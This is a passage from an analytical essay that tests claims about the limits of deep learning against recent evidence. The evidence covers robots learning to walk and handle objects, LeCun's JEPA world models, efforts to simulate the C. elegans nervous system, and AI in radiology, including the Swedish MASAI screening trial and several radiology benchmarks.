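Current methods still need a simulator, and Allyn-Feuer and Sanders count that against them. But a walking simulator is easy to reuse. It contains solid bodies, gravity and friction, which are the same for every legged robot, so a new robot mainly needs a new description of its body. A driving simulator, by contrast, has to contain believable pedestrians. Both studies used general physics software that other laboratories also use.

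Researchers still have to do some tedious engineering for each task, but far less than Boston Dynamics did over thirty years. Radosavovic and colleagues tuned their reward by trial and error. Haarnoja and colleagues designed key poses by hand for getting up, and at first they had to teach getting up and scoring separately. When they tried to teach everything at once, the robots either rolled along the ground or stood upright and never learned to score.

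Recent progress in walking and working robots did not need an algorithmic breakthrough after 2023. The transformer, domain randomisation and the reinforcement learning algorithm that trained Digit all date from about 2017. The main change was that physics simulators moved onto graphics chips, which made simulated practice faster.

The comparison with ants also looks less damaging to current algorithms than it did. If each of an ant's 250,000 neurons has even ten connections, the ant has 2.5 million connections, more than the number of weights in Digit's controller. The ant does far more with its brain, since it also sees, smells and navigates. But it needs little practice because its nervous system evolved over millions of generations. Digit's hours in the simulator partly substitute for that evolution.

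### Why hands are harder than feet

Most physical jobs consist of handling things, so a robot that can walk is not yet much use to an employer. Simulation helps much less with handling than with walking. When a robot walks, its feet touch mostly hard ground at a few points, and the next step can correct a small error. When it picks something up, it doesn't know the object's weight, softness or slipperiness in advance. A slightly weak grip can drop a cup and end the attempt, so a small error in simulated friction can turn a success into a failure. Cloth, food and cables also change shape under the fingers, which takes a lot of computation to simulate.

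Many developers therefore collect training data in the real world. A person steers the robot's arms by remote control while a computer records the camera images and the movements, and a network then learns to imitate the movements. Each hour of data takes at least an hour of somebody's work. Language models could be trained on text people had already written for other reasons, but no comparable archive of robot movements existed.

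Vision-language-action models are an attempt to get around this shortage. Developers start with a foundation model trained on images and text from the internet, so it already connects the word "banana" with the look of a banana. They then train it on robot recordings to predict the human operator's next movement from the current camera picture, the position of the joints and an instruction such as "put the banana in the bowl". Some models divide each movement into numbered steps and predict them one at a time, as a language model predicts words. Others start from random numbers and refine them over several rounds into a short, smooth sequence of movements, a technique called flow matching.

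Google DeepMind's RT-2 made the approach widely known in July 2023, shortly after Allyn-Feuer and Sanders wrote. Datasets have grown quickly since then. The San Francisco company Physical Intelligence trained its first model, π0, on about 10,000 hours of robot data in 2024. Its successor, π0.5, learned household work partly from about 400 hours of recordings in roughly 100 homes. It could then clean kitchens and bedrooms in homes not in the data, though with mistakes. Generalist AI, another American start-up, announced in November 2025 that it had 270,000 hours of data on handling objects, and that results improved predictably as the data grew. Google DeepMind reported that its Gemini Robotics model could learn some short new tasks from as few as 100 demonstrations. The developers ran and reported these tests themselves.

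*VLA-JEPA* (2026) reports weaker results for the two Physical Intelligence models, in tests comparing them with the paper's own new model. π0.5 and the new model each succeeded in about half of their attempts to pick up a banana. With only ten attempts per task, the true rate could be anywhere from about 20% to 80%. Peaches were harder because of their irregular shape, and the robot often moved outside its safety limits. In a task with a shelf, π0 and π0.5 ran straight into it. The new model approached from a better angle but also failed.

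The most telling failure was that neither π0 nor π0.5 tried again after missing a grasp. Their training data contained no demonstrations of a robot reopening its gripper and retrying. Models trained to imitate good drivers similarly lack examples of recovering from mistakes. The new model did try again, which *VLA-JEPA* attributes to the model's earlier training on videos of people, who often fumble and retry. According to the paper, retrying requires no new knowledge of physics, only knowing when to do it.

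A broader dataset seems to have fixed the problem without a new way of learning, which supports the view that more data will be enough. But a toddler who misses a banana reaches for it again without having watched a recording of someone doing so. If developers have to find a dataset for every gap this obvious, they lack the general learning method that Allyn-Feuer and Sanders describe.

### LeCun's alternative

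Yann LeCun thinks the method itself has to change. He shared the Turing Award, the main prize in computer science, for his work on neural networks, and was Meta's chief AI scientist until he left in late 2025 to found the company AMI Labs. In a Paris lecture in September 2026, reported in Alliancy's *les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine* (2026), he said language models are very limited and not a viable route to human-like intelligence.

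His argument, as *The Annotated JEPA* (Litman, 2026) explains it, starts from what a network has to predict. Text is already a compressed form of knowledge, and predicting the next word requires a model of how people communicate. A robot needs to know what will happen if it pushes a cup. It could learn this by predicting the next frame of a video, pixel by pixel, but most pixels show things like reflections and the texture of the tablecloth, which are hard to predict and irrelevant to the cup.

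LeCun's proposal is the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. An encoder network turns an image or video into a list of numbers, its representation, and a second network predicts the representation of a part that it can't see. In simplified form, training minimises

error = distance between g(f(x), p) and f′(y)

where x is the visible part, y is the hidden part and p describes where the hidden part is. The encoder is f, the predictor is g, and f′ is a copy of the encoder that changes more slowly. Because the error concerns only representations, the encoder can leave out a flickering reflection at no cost.

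The encoder could also leave out everything by producing the same numbers for every video. The predictions would then be perfect but useless, a failure known as collapse. The slow copy helps prevent this because training doesn't directly adjust it to make the prediction easier. Some newer versions instead require the representations of different inputs to spread out in a round cloud, so they can't all be the same.

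### What V-JEPA 2 did with a robot arm

The best-known test of the idea on real robots is *V-JEPA 2* (2025), from Meta. Its 1.2-billion-weight model first learned from more than a million hours of video. The researchers then trained a predictor on just 62 hours of robot-arm recordings, without labels or rewards. The predictor takes the current scene and a possible movement, and estimates the representation of the scene that would follow. A network that predicts the consequences of actions is one kind of world model.

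An operator gives the system a picture of the goal, such as the cup in its new place. The system tries out 800 random movements in the predictor, keeps those whose predicted result is closest to the goal, samples new movements around them and repeats this for ten rounds. The arm carries out the best movement, the camera takes a new picture and the planning starts again. Each movement takes about 16 seconds to plan and covers at most about 13 centimetres, so carrying a cup half a metre takes over a minute. Planning with Cosmos, Nvidia's video-generating model, took about four minutes per movement.

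The researchers tried the system in two laboratories where they had collected no training data, with ten attempts at each task in each laboratory.

| Task | First laboratory | Second laboratory | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 70% | 60% | 65% |
| Grasp a box | 30% | 20% | 25% |
| Move while holding a cup | 90% | 60% | 75% |
| Pick up a cup and put it in place | 80% | 80% | 80% |
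| Pick up a box and put it in place | 80% | 50% | 65% |

Press accounts usually give 65% to 80% for picking up and placing, and leave out the 25% for grasping a box. Oddly, the longer task with the same box went better. The Robot Report says the system received a series of pictures of intermediate goals for harder tasks, so a person had done part of the planning, which may explain the difference. *Meta, l’IA che prevede il mondo* (2026) adds that these were controlled laboratories and that the model had already seen videos of robots. Still, 62 hours is very little robot data for a system that works at all with unfamiliar objects in an unfamiliar room.

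Two papers from October 2026 address the weak points. H-JEPA, whose five authors include LeCun, stacks several predictors. The top one looks furthest ahead, and its predictions become intermediate goals for the one below, so in principle nobody has to supply the pictures. *LeWAM* (Balestriero, 2026) trains scene prediction and movement choice together. Compared with earlier JEPA systems, success rose from 28.6% to 89.7% on tasks with a lot of contact and from 10.9% to 46.2%, still less than half, on long tasks. Planning was 32 times faster.

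It is also uncertain how much of the benefit comes from planning. *World Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2026), a survey, warns that a robot model with a built-in predictor may do better only because training gave it a better representation of the scene. To find out, researchers have to remove or isolate the predictor and test again. *VLA-JEPA* shows that the two approaches are compatible by adding LeCun's kind of prediction to a vision-language-action model, though the addition made no visible difference on the banana task.

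AMI Labs is well funded but has few results so far. It raised $1.03 billion in its first funding round, according to Financial Express' *AI godfather Yann LeCun’s AMI Labs raises $1 billion funding*, and its chief executive, Alexandre LeBrun, said the company would begin with fundamental research and would not have a product within months. LeCun gave no date for its first world model. In June, Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) said new papers from his circle support the JEPA training target but are also evidence that current models are brittle. The robot results above come from Meta, and they don't show a JEPA system doing a day's useful work.

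### Handling against the three tests

Robots that handle objects are far less reliable than a competent person. A robot that dropped half the bananas it handled could not do a packer's job. Even with a 99% success rate, a warehouse that moves 10,000 items a day would have 100 failures a day, and people would have to deal with each one.

The other two tests are more encouraging. Both π0.5 and V-JEPA 2 start with broad data not collected for any particular job. A new task may then need only 100 demonstrations, or in V-JEPA 2's case a picture of the goal, and engineers don't have to write code for each kind of object. In this respect handling is closer to a general method than driving, since Waymo's data, maps and engineering serve only cars. The robot recordings are still expensive, but developers can spread their cost over many tasks.

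It remains unclear how much more data robots would need to become reliable. Success in a few simple tasks is weak evidence, because the last few per cent of reliability depends on rare situations, which take far more data to cover. If existing vision-language-action models become dependable with ten times the recordings, at a price that customers will pay, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders were wrong about handling too. If the models level off at success rates like those for the banana, something like LeCun's proposal becomes more attractive. It would count as a new method within deep learning, since a JEPA is still a layered network that learns by gradient descent. It would also support Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's claim that the networks of 2023 lacked a way of learning.

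## The simulated worm

After the ant, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders discuss *Caenorhabditis elegans*, a roundworm about a millimetre long whose nervous system is more than 800 times smaller than the ant's. An adult has 302 neurons, and biologists published a map of the connections between them, called a connectome, in 1986. OpenWorm, an international open-source project, has spent more than a decade trying to build a copy of the animal in software. The project aims to understand how the worm's behaviour emerges from its physiology, according to *OpenWorm* (Szigeti, Gleeson and colleagues, 2014).

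Allyn-Feuer and Sanders thought that simulating the worm "should be easy, or at least possible", because its few neurons are fully mapped and large datasets record what a worm senses and what it does next. So when the simulated worm still couldn't crawl or eat in 2023, they blamed the algorithms.

### The forecasts, and a crawl without neurons

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders say project leaders predicted success by 2014, or by 2020 at the latest. Both dates seem to come from a different project. In 2011 David Dalrymple, a researcher at MIT, wrote that he would be "Extremely Surprised" if the problem were still open in 2020, according to Asterisk's *We can, must, and will simulate nematode brains* (2025). He also expected to finish within two or three years, which would explain the earlier date. Dalrymple wanted to stimulate the neurons of living worms with light, many thousands of times, whereas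 OpenWorm largely used data from dead ones. He later abandoned the project, and the problem was still open in 2025, according to Asterisk.

The simulated body could crawl, though, when simulated neurons weren't driving its muscles. On a poster from the same year, OpenWorm (2023) showed it crawling over a wet surface at 0.1 to 0.3 millimetres a second, about as fast as a real worm. The developers had generated the muscle contractions artificially, as waves that travel along the body. Boyle, Berri and Cohen, in *Gait modulation in C. elegans*, had earlier built a simpler model whose control system responded to feedback from the body. It could swim in liquid, crawl on gel and use the gaits in between. So people could make a simulated worm crawl long before 2023, but they couldn't get the crawling to emerge from a faithful copy of the worm's own neurons.

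### What a wiring diagram leaves out

To simulate a nervous system, a programmer needs a rule for how each neuron's activity changes. A common simplified rule is

τᵢ × (rate of change of Vᵢ) = −Vᵢ + Σⱼ wᵢⱼ f(Vⱼ) + Iᵢ

Here Vᵢ is the activity of neuron i and Iᵢ is its input from the senses. As in an artificial network, the neuron sums its inputs f(Vⱼ), weighted by the connection strengths wᵢⱼ. Without input its activity fades, at a speed that depends on τᵢ. The connectome shows which neurons touch and how many contacts they share, which gives a rough guess at the size of w, but it doesn't show τ, f or the true size of w.

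It doesn't reliably give the sign of w either. A positive connection excites the next neuron, and a negative one inhibits it. Biologists can guess the sign from the genes active in the two cells, but the guess can be wrong. *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans* (Randi, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) points out that one of the worm's neurons, AFD, has the machinery to inhibit its neighbour AIY, yet excites AIY by releasing a different chemical.

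The cells also differ electrically, and few people have measured how. OpenWorm (2026) plans to calibrate all its simulated neurons with measurements from about 20 real ones.

Some signals bypass the wiring. Neurons release neuropeptides, small protein-like molecules that drift through the surrounding fluid and affect cells with a matching receptor. Ripoll-Sánchez, Watteyne and colleagues (2023), in *The neuropeptidergic connectome of C. elegans*, mapped these wireless links, and OpenWorm counts 31,479 interactions in the map.

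### Stimulating one neuron at a time

Randi and colleagues measured the signals directly. They engineered worms whose neurons become active when hit by a laser and glow more brightly when active. They held each worm still under a microscope, stimulated one neuron every 30 seconds and recorded the responses of the others. Using 113 worms, they covered 23,433 pairs of neurons, about two-thirds of all possible pairs in the head.

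Only 6% of the pairs of neurons passed a strict test for a reliable response. Many pairs with a direct connection in the wiring diagram reliably showed no response, while some neurons responded strongly to others despite having almost no wired path between them.

The team then tested how well the wiring diagram predicted these responses. They ran a simulation with connection strengths based on the number of contacts and signs guessed from gene activity, stimulated each simulated neuron and compared the results with the real responses. They scored the match using R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for guessing the average response every time. The simulation scored below 0. They then used a fitting procedure to find the best strength and sign for every wired connection, without adding new connections. The match improved but was still poor.

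Wireless signalling by chemicals called neuropeptides explains part of the mismatch. In mutant worms that can't release neuropeptides normally, the responses agreed somewhat better with the wiring. The team found 53 pairs of neurons that seem to communicate only through neuropeptides, and some of these signals took less than a second. Biologists had mostly thought that neuropeptides acted more slowly, making neurons more or less excitable. Randi and colleagues accept that wrong assumptions in their simulation, such as those about timing, may also explain some of the mismatch.

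Predictions from the measurements were more accurate than predictions from the anatomy. For each pair of neurons that responded, the team worked out a curve, called a kernel, that converts the first neuron's activity into the second's response over time. A simulation built from these kernels best predicted which neurons are active together in an unstimulated worm. Even this simulation involved some fitting, because its best result depended on choosing which six neurons to drive.

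The atlas is still far from describing a worm behaving normally. The worms couldn't move during the recordings, and even when free, the engineered strain crawls at 0.02 to 0.03 millimetres a second, compared with 0.15 for ordinary worms. Stimulating one neuron at a time also can't show what happens when several act together.

### Worms that crawl after fitting

Other researchers have used training to set the connection strengths that nobody has measured. *Optimization of connectome weights for a neural network model* (2025) describes a model whose wiring came from the worm. Connection strengths taken directly from the anatomy did not produce behaviour, but once the model had learned its strengths through training, it could crawl both forwards and backwards.

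BAAIWorm, which Chinese researchers published in Nature Computational Science in December 2024, puts a detailed neural network into a soft body in a simulated fluid. The concentration of food affects the sensory neurons, the network drives the muscles, and the movement changes what the worm senses next. According to OpenWorm, the team fitted the strength of each synapse (the contact through which one neuron signals to another) by gradient descent, using recordings of activity across the whole brain.

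The 2026 review *From small brains to smart machines* suggests that a brain, body and environment model of this kind could replace some slow experiments on live worms. That depends on whether the model can predict the results of experiments it was not fitted to. Simulated movement towards food is weak evidence that it can, because many different synapse settings might produce that movement. A harder test is to silence a neuron in the model, predict the change in behaviour, and then check the prediction by silencing the same neuron in a live worm.

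*A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics* (2025) models only the neurons that switch the worm between forward and backward movement. It repeats the stimulation experiment of Randi and colleagues in the model, stimulating one neuron at a time. Without stimulation, the forward neurons settle at a higher level than the reversal neurons, so the model is biased towards forward movement.

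OpenWorm has moved more slowly. The project states in its *Frequently Asked Questions* that it now simulates crawling with 302 neurons, 95 muscles and a physical body, and that it has checked the movement against recordings of real worms. Its February 2026 roadmap describes a more limited simulation. All 302 neurons are identical, with electrical properties borrowed from muscle. The runs that produce movement last 15 milliseconds, enough time for a real worm crawling at 0.2 millimetres a second to advance 0.003 millimetres. The software for checking movement against real worms is broken, and the neurons get no feedback from the body. The simulated worm also can't eat, because it has no pharynx, the muscular throat that pumps in food. The project hopes to add one by June 2027.

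### A fly's brain, and a worm's brain in a fly's body

Fruit flies have a brain about 500 times as large as the worm's, and researchers now have complete wiring diagrams for them too. In March 2026 the head of Eon Systems announced that the company had uploaded one. Andregg (2026), in *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly*, claimed "91% behavior accuracy". The simulation used the connections between neurons, the number of contacts in each connection, which neurons excite and which inhibit, and a simple model of a neuron that gradually leaks charge and fires when it has accumulated enough.

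Eon Systems explained that it had joined existing models of the fly's brain, vision and body. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* objected that the company had at first offered little more than a video, and that its fly seemed to have no model of a spinal cord. That omission would be serious, because a fly's nerve cord, its equivalent of the spinal cord, contains the neurons that drive the legs. If the simulation left them out, something other than the fly's own circuits must have coordinated the steps.

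In 2014, a robot controlled by the worm's connectome attracted similar excitement, but its builder had apparently set the weight of every connection to +1 or −1, according to *We Haven't Uploaded Worms*.

The vision model that Eon reused is more impressive. Its developers held the wiring between 64 types of visual cell fixed and trained the network to perform a task. These two constraints were enough to predict the activity of real neurons across the part of the visual system that detects motion. So when the wiring data is good and a circuit's purpose is known, training can sometimes fill in properties that nobody has measured.

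It can also hide incorrect wiring. Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *The digital sphinx* by connecting a simulated worm brain to a simulated fly body. They fed readings from 148 sensors in the fly's body into the worm's 82 sensory neurons at random, and left the worm's own connections untrained. They used reinforcement learning to train a separate network that turned the activity of the worm's motor neurons into forces on the fly's six legs, rewarding it for imitating the joint movements of real flies.

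The model walked much like a real fly, although worms have no legs and a fly's legs alone have more motor neurons than a worm has neurons. Brunton and colleagues call the model scientifically meaningless. All the learning took place in the added network, and they argue that a randomly connected network could have done as well as the worm's brain. Brunton had seen several grant applications for similar projects, according to The Transmitter's *Digital sphinx raises questions about connectome models*, so the warning was not aimed only at Eon.

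Better wiring maps will remove some guesswork. A wiring diagram published in Nature in June 2026 traces how the fly's central nervous system interacts with the rest of its body, according to The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new ‘embodied’ connectome reveals*. Researchers with such a map still have to measure or fit the properties of individual neurons and synapses, and find out how motor signals produce force in the muscles.

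### From the worm to AGI

OpenWorm's slow progress is weak evidence that a learning method is missing, because the project hardly uses learning. Its developers want to trace the cause of every behaviour, so they allow black-box machine learning only at the boundaries of the model, never as a replacement for its mechanistic core. Like Boston Dynamics' hand-written control, the project is a poor guide to what neural networks can learn. Other researchers did let a computer learn the missing parameter values, and their simulated animals moved.

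Most of what OpenWorm lacks is measurements. A record of what a worm senses and does could train a network to imitate its behavior, but many different networks could do that, and the sphinx suggests that some of them would have entirely the wrong wiring. Researchers need data from living neurons to pick out the network that works like a worm. Randi and colleagues published their atlas only in November 2023, after Allyn-Feuer and Sanders had written their paper.

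Their fitting experiment does not rule out a deeper problem, because even the best strengths and signs gave a poor match. More fitting of the same model would not have been enough. But the remedy was at least partly to add a kind of signal that the model had left out. Finding such a signal is a discovery about worms, and a better learning algorithm would still have been fitting the same incomplete model.

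How much the project's failure shows also depends on the project's size. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders cite a 2021 post, *Whole Brain Emulation*, for the history of failed forecasts. A commenter on that post argued that simulating 302 neurons should need far less computing power than an ordinary embedded computer has, and that a poorly funded group's failure is little evidence of difficulty. He compared the problem to landing rockets upright. Airliners could land automatically in 1964, but SpaceX didn't land a rocket after a launch until 2015, and a small laboratory's failure to do it in the 1970s would have been a bad reason to expect a delay of centuries. The point about funding is fair, but the comparison assumes that simulating the worm, like landing a rocket, is mainly an engineering problem.

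Allyn-Feuer and Sanders can answer some of this. They don't expect AGI to come from brain simulation, and they chose the worm to show that people still struggle to reproduce "the functions and outputs of even the tiniest brains".

The reply no longer works well for outputs such as crawling, since fitted models can produce them. It is stronger for functions such as learning and memory, which the worm manages with 302 neurons. The simulations described here are attempts to reproduce its movement. If biologists worked out how such a small nervous system learns from little experience, engineers might be able to use the same principle. *OpenWorm*, a 2018 overview of the project of the same name, mentions a related hope among AI researchers that feedback between senses and movement could help future systems learn from less data than deep learning needs.

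But ignorance about worms is a problem for AI only if engineers need to know what worms do. The engineers who taught the robot Digit to walk didn't need to know how an ant walks. The worm would be much better evidence for Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's argument if somebody showed that it learns in a way current networks can't match at a realistic cost, but no simulation has come close to testing that.

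## Radiology

Radiologists are doctors who interpret medical images such as X-rays and CT scans. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, compared them to the cartoon coyote that has run off a cliff but hasn't looked down yet. "People should stop training radiologists now," he said. He thought it was completely obvious that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, though he allowed that it might take ten.

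Allyn-Feuer and Sanders checked the forecast after seven years. American regulators had approved about 200 algorithms by then, but radiologists were in short supply worldwide because training programmes had not kept pace with an ageing population.

In May 2025 Hinton told the New York Times that he had spoken too broadly in his forecast and had meant only image analysis, and that he was wrong about the timing but not the direction, according to AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists*. In a June 2026 interview quoted in Townhall's *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do* (2026), he gave two reasons for the error. Cheaper and faster reading had led hospitals to do more scans, and he had based his idea of the profession on a former student who disliked people and spent his days interpreting scans alone.

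Neither reason concerns what a network can learn. Hinton predicted that software would read scans better than doctors and that hospitals would therefore need fewer doctors. The second prediction has clearly failed. Whether the first has come true depends on which scans the software has to read.

### More software and more radiologists

In 2025 American hospitals offered a record 1,208 training places in diagnostic radiology, and vacancy rates were the highest ever; radiologists earned $520,000 on average, over 48% more than in 2015, according to Mousa's *AI isn't replacing radiologists* in Works in Progress. The Mayo Clinic in Minnesota has increased its radiology staff by 55% since 2016, to 400, according to Radiology Business' *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner's prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete*. One of the clinic's radiologists helped develop an AI tool that saves her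 15 to 30 minutes on each kidney image, according to The Star's *Your AI radiologist will not be with you soon* (2025).

The supply of software has grown even faster. Mousa counted more than 700 radiology models cleared by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Assodigitale's *L'IA non sostituisce i radiologi, ma ne trasforma profondamente il lavoro* (2026) puts the total for all medical AI devices at about 1,400 at the start of 2026, with three quarters of them, or roughly 1,000, in radiology.

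The number is so large partly because most models look for a single finding in a single type of image, such as nodules in a chest CT. About 60% of models deal with stroke, breast cancer or lung cancer, which account for only a minority of scans. To cover even a modest part of a day's work, a radiologist would have to switch between dozens of models and ask each one the right question. A 2024 investigation estimated that 48% of radiologists used AI at all. In a 2025 survey, only 19% of respondents who had started using it reported a high degree of success.

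### The Swedish screening trial

Breast screening is the narrowest and most repetitive part of radiology, but the first software for it did worse in clinics than in trials. The FDA approved the software in 1998, after trials in which doctors did better with it than without it. By 2010 doctors were using it on about 74% of American mammograms. But Mousa reports that at seven clinics that adopted it, doctors performed 20% more biopsies without finding more cancer. In a 2004 experiment, specialists who saw the software's prompts identified barely half of the cancers, while others who read the same films unaided found 68%. Many of those who saw the prompts seem to have taken the absence of one as a sign that the film showed no cancer.

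A good trial therefore has to test doctors and software together, in ordinary screening, and then wait to see which cancers they missed. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports the final results of one such trial, MASAI, which randomly assigned 105,934 women in Sweden to two groups. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other group, software gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10 and highlighted suspicious areas. One radiologist read the mammograms that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. The software's developers had trained and tested it on more than 200,000 mammograms, according to The ASCO Post's *Randomized trial shows AI-supported mammography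 improves sensitivity and lowers interval cancer rate*.

The main measure was the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between a clear screening result and the next scheduled screening. The rates below come from HealthDay's *AI-supported mammography screening noninferior to double reading for interval cancer rate* (2026), and the other figures come from epocrates' *AI-assisted mammography matches standard double reading in major screening*.

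| | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers that screening caught) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer who got a clear result) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists in the AI group also had 44% less reading to do, and they found 29% more cancers.

With almost 53,000 women in each group, the rates correspond to about 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without. A difference of 11 could easily be chance. The trial was a test of whether screening with AI was no worse, and it passed, but press reports that AI "cuts" interval cancers by 12% claim more than that. The sensitivity figures need some care too. Sensitivity here is

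cancers found at screening ÷ (cancers found at screening + interval cancers)

By back-calculation, screening found about 340 cancers with AI and 260 without. The improvement therefore comes mostly from the 80 or so extra cancers found, and only slightly from fewer cancers appearing later. Some of the extra cancers may have been slow-growing tumours that would have surfaced after the two years or never caused harm. The AI group had 21% fewer large interval cancers, which is somewhat reassuring, though the counts are small.

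MASAI is still good evidence that software can take over most of a second reader's work on this one task, though at least one person read every mammogram in the AI group. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders would expect current methods to succeed here, since the task is narrow and the dataset is large.

### Hard cases and knowing when to stop

*Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues, 2025) tested general-purpose AI models on complex cases that researchers at Ashoka University in India had chosen because radiologists struggle with them. Qualified radiologists got 83% right and the best model about 30%. *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (Singh, 2025) reported that two months later Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro reached 51%, overtaking trainee radiologists, who had scored 45%.

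The second version has 200 cases, and the model rates its confidence in each diagnosis from 0 to 4. A correct answer earns more points at higher confidence, a wrong answer loses the same number, and "I don't know" scores zero. A reader who knows the answer in half of the cases can earn 1,000 of the possible 2,000 points by answering those with full confidence and passing on the rest. A reader who knows just as many but answers every case with full confidence, and gets the other half wrong, scores zero.

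Radiologists scored 988.7, so the cases were hard for them too. The best of 16 models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, scored 758, according to The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*. Gemini 3 Pro came close to the radiologists on accuracy alone, so the remaining gap is largely due to the models' failure to recognise their own limits, a weakness they also have outside medicine. Several models would have scored much better if they had said "I don't know" more often.

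*ABRA* (2026) tests AI agents on tasks closer to a radiologist's actual job. The agents operate the viewing software that radiologists use, look up information about the scans and submit their results. In one version of the tasks, they received the correct findings and only had to enter them. In the other, they had to find the lesions themselves. When the task was to mark findings on the images, the ten models scored between 0.69 and 1.00 with the findings supplied. Without them, the best model scored 0.25 and four scored zero. This suggests that in mid-2026 the main difficulty was still reading the scans, the skill Hinton had expected AI to master first, rather than operating the software. Developers have released stronger models since, so the scores are likely to date quickly.

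### Why accuracy falls at the next hospital

Mousa writes that a model's accuracy can drop by up to 20 percentage points when researchers test it on scans from hospitals that supplied none of its training data. The original score was too high, so part of the drop isn't a real loss of accuracy.

One cause is leakage, in which information from the test set gets into the training set. If a hospital has scanned many patients several times and the developers divide the images at random, some patients will appear in both sets. The network can then score well by recognising those patients' anatomy, which doesn't help it with new patients. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders add that developers can't remove every such link because they rarely have a record of everything that two scans might share. Scores also come out too high when developers try many versions of a model and report whichever did best on the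 test, since some of its lead was luck. Better test design would fix these problems without any new algorithm.

The rest of the drop is real. Scanners differ in contrast and noise, and hospitals differ in how they position patients and record diagnoses. Gradient descent trains the network to use whatever patterns lower its error on the training scans, including patterns that hold at only one hospital. Developers also often leave blurred images out of training sets and keep only cases with an undisputed diagnosis, which tend to be the easy ones. Mousa describes a model that labels surgical staples as bleeding because they make bright streaks. A Spanish radiologist quoted in Xataka's *La IA no ha acabado con los radiólogos* complains that chest X-ray software often mistakes a nipple for a possible tumour.

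Different patients can make a tool less useful even if its error rates stay the same. Take a network that catches 90% of pneumonias and correctly clears 90% of everyone else. If a share p of the patients have pneumonia, the share of its alarms that are right is

0.9p ÷ (0.9p + 0.1(1 − p))

About 69% of the alarms are correct at a hospital where 20% of patients have pneumonia, but only about 16% are correct at one where 2% have it, and doctors there soon learn to ignore the alarms.

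Rare conditions are the hardest part, for the same reason that rare events are in driving. The First Affiliated Hospital of Zhejiang University, a large hospital in China, does 4,000 to 5,000 CT scans a day. A condition that appears in one scan in 50,000 would turn up there about 30 times a year, but a small hospital might not see a case for years. Kevin Fischer, the radiology entrepreneur, says that radiologists need only one example because they have a mental three-dimensional model of the brain and its physical behaviour. They first notice that a structure "feels" off, then work out the cause. A network trained to answer yes or no about a listed disease does a different task, which may be part of why it needs so many more examples.

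### One model for 146 conditions

In 2023 a developer who wanted to cover another disease usually needed another dataset. DAMO Academy, the research arm of the Chinese company Alibaba, spent years building separate models for cancers of the pancreas, stomach, bowel and oesophagus. Each took at least two or three years of collecting and labelling cases, training and testing. One of its engineers wondered whether they would ever finish at that rate, according to 新智元's *Hinton错了！中国AI登顶Science，全球首个专家级通用影像AI来了* (2026).

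Its new model, DAMO RADAR, which the journal Science published in September 2026, covers 146 conditions in abdominal CT scans. It needs no labels made for the purpose because it learns from the reports that radiologists had already written. One network turns the scan into numbers and another does the same for the text. Training brings the numbers for a scan close to those for its own report. To check for a condition, the model then compares the scan with two phrases. In simplified form,

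score = similarity(scan, "liver cyst") − similarity(scan, "no liver cyst")

Earlier attempts to do this with a whole abdomen had failed because a small lesion was hard to pick out among so many organs and the network learned shortcuts. After watching radiologists check one organ at a time, the engineers made the model match each organ with the sentences about it.

The usual measure for such models is the AUC, the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen patient with the condition a higher score than one without it. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. RADAR averaged 0.913 in internal tests and only slightly less, about 0.895, at eight other hospitals. On 27,267 emergency scans, a setting the team had not trained it for, it averaged 0.904 over 17 conditions. In a reading test, it was more accurate on average than 23 of the 26 radiologists. Radiologists read scans 30.7%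 faster when they used it.

An AUC of 0.9 still leaves many false alarms when a model checks every patient for 146 conditions. If each check wrongly flagged 5% of the people without the condition, a healthy patient would get about seven false alarms, more than an experienced radiologist would report.

Like RADAR, Stanford's Merlin is a broad model. It was trained on 15,000 CT scans with their reports and handles 750 tasks, according to *One AI Model, 750 Tasks* (2026). The Australian company Harrison.ai trained its model on about 6 million studies. *Harrison.ai Releases Harrison.Rad 1.5, a Radiology Foundation Model* (2026) reports that the model passed an exam for British radiologists that every general model the company tested failed. But the company ran that comparison itself, and in RadLE's second version, specialised medical models scored well below the leading general ones. Answer format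 may explain some of the disagreement. In Harrison.ai's own *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 came last on one measure, possibly because it didn't write its answers in the expected style.

Foundation models have therefore greatly reduced the need for a separate dataset for each disease, at least for conditions that appear often in old reports. They still need large archives of medical images, but hospitals produce those routinely. This weakens the claim that current methods need a giant dataset for every task. The change also required no algorithmic breakthrough, because researchers were already training networks on pairs of images and text before 2023. RADAR's organ-by-organ design is ingenious engineering for radiology, but it has no obvious use in unrelated jobs. Narrow models are still more precise, which is why HKUST SmartX Lab's *Towards generalizable AI in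 medicine via Generalist–Specialist Collaboration* (2026) uses a general model to make the final diagnosis with input from specialised ones.

### Reading scans and being a radiologist

Even software that read every scan perfectly would not do a radiologist's whole job. A study of three hospitals in 2012 found that radiologists spent only 36% of their time interpreting images. They spent the rest supervising scans, discussing results with other doctors, teaching and checking whether a requested scan was the right one. The share spent interpreting images is probably higher for the many radiologists who now work remotely and seldom meet a patient.

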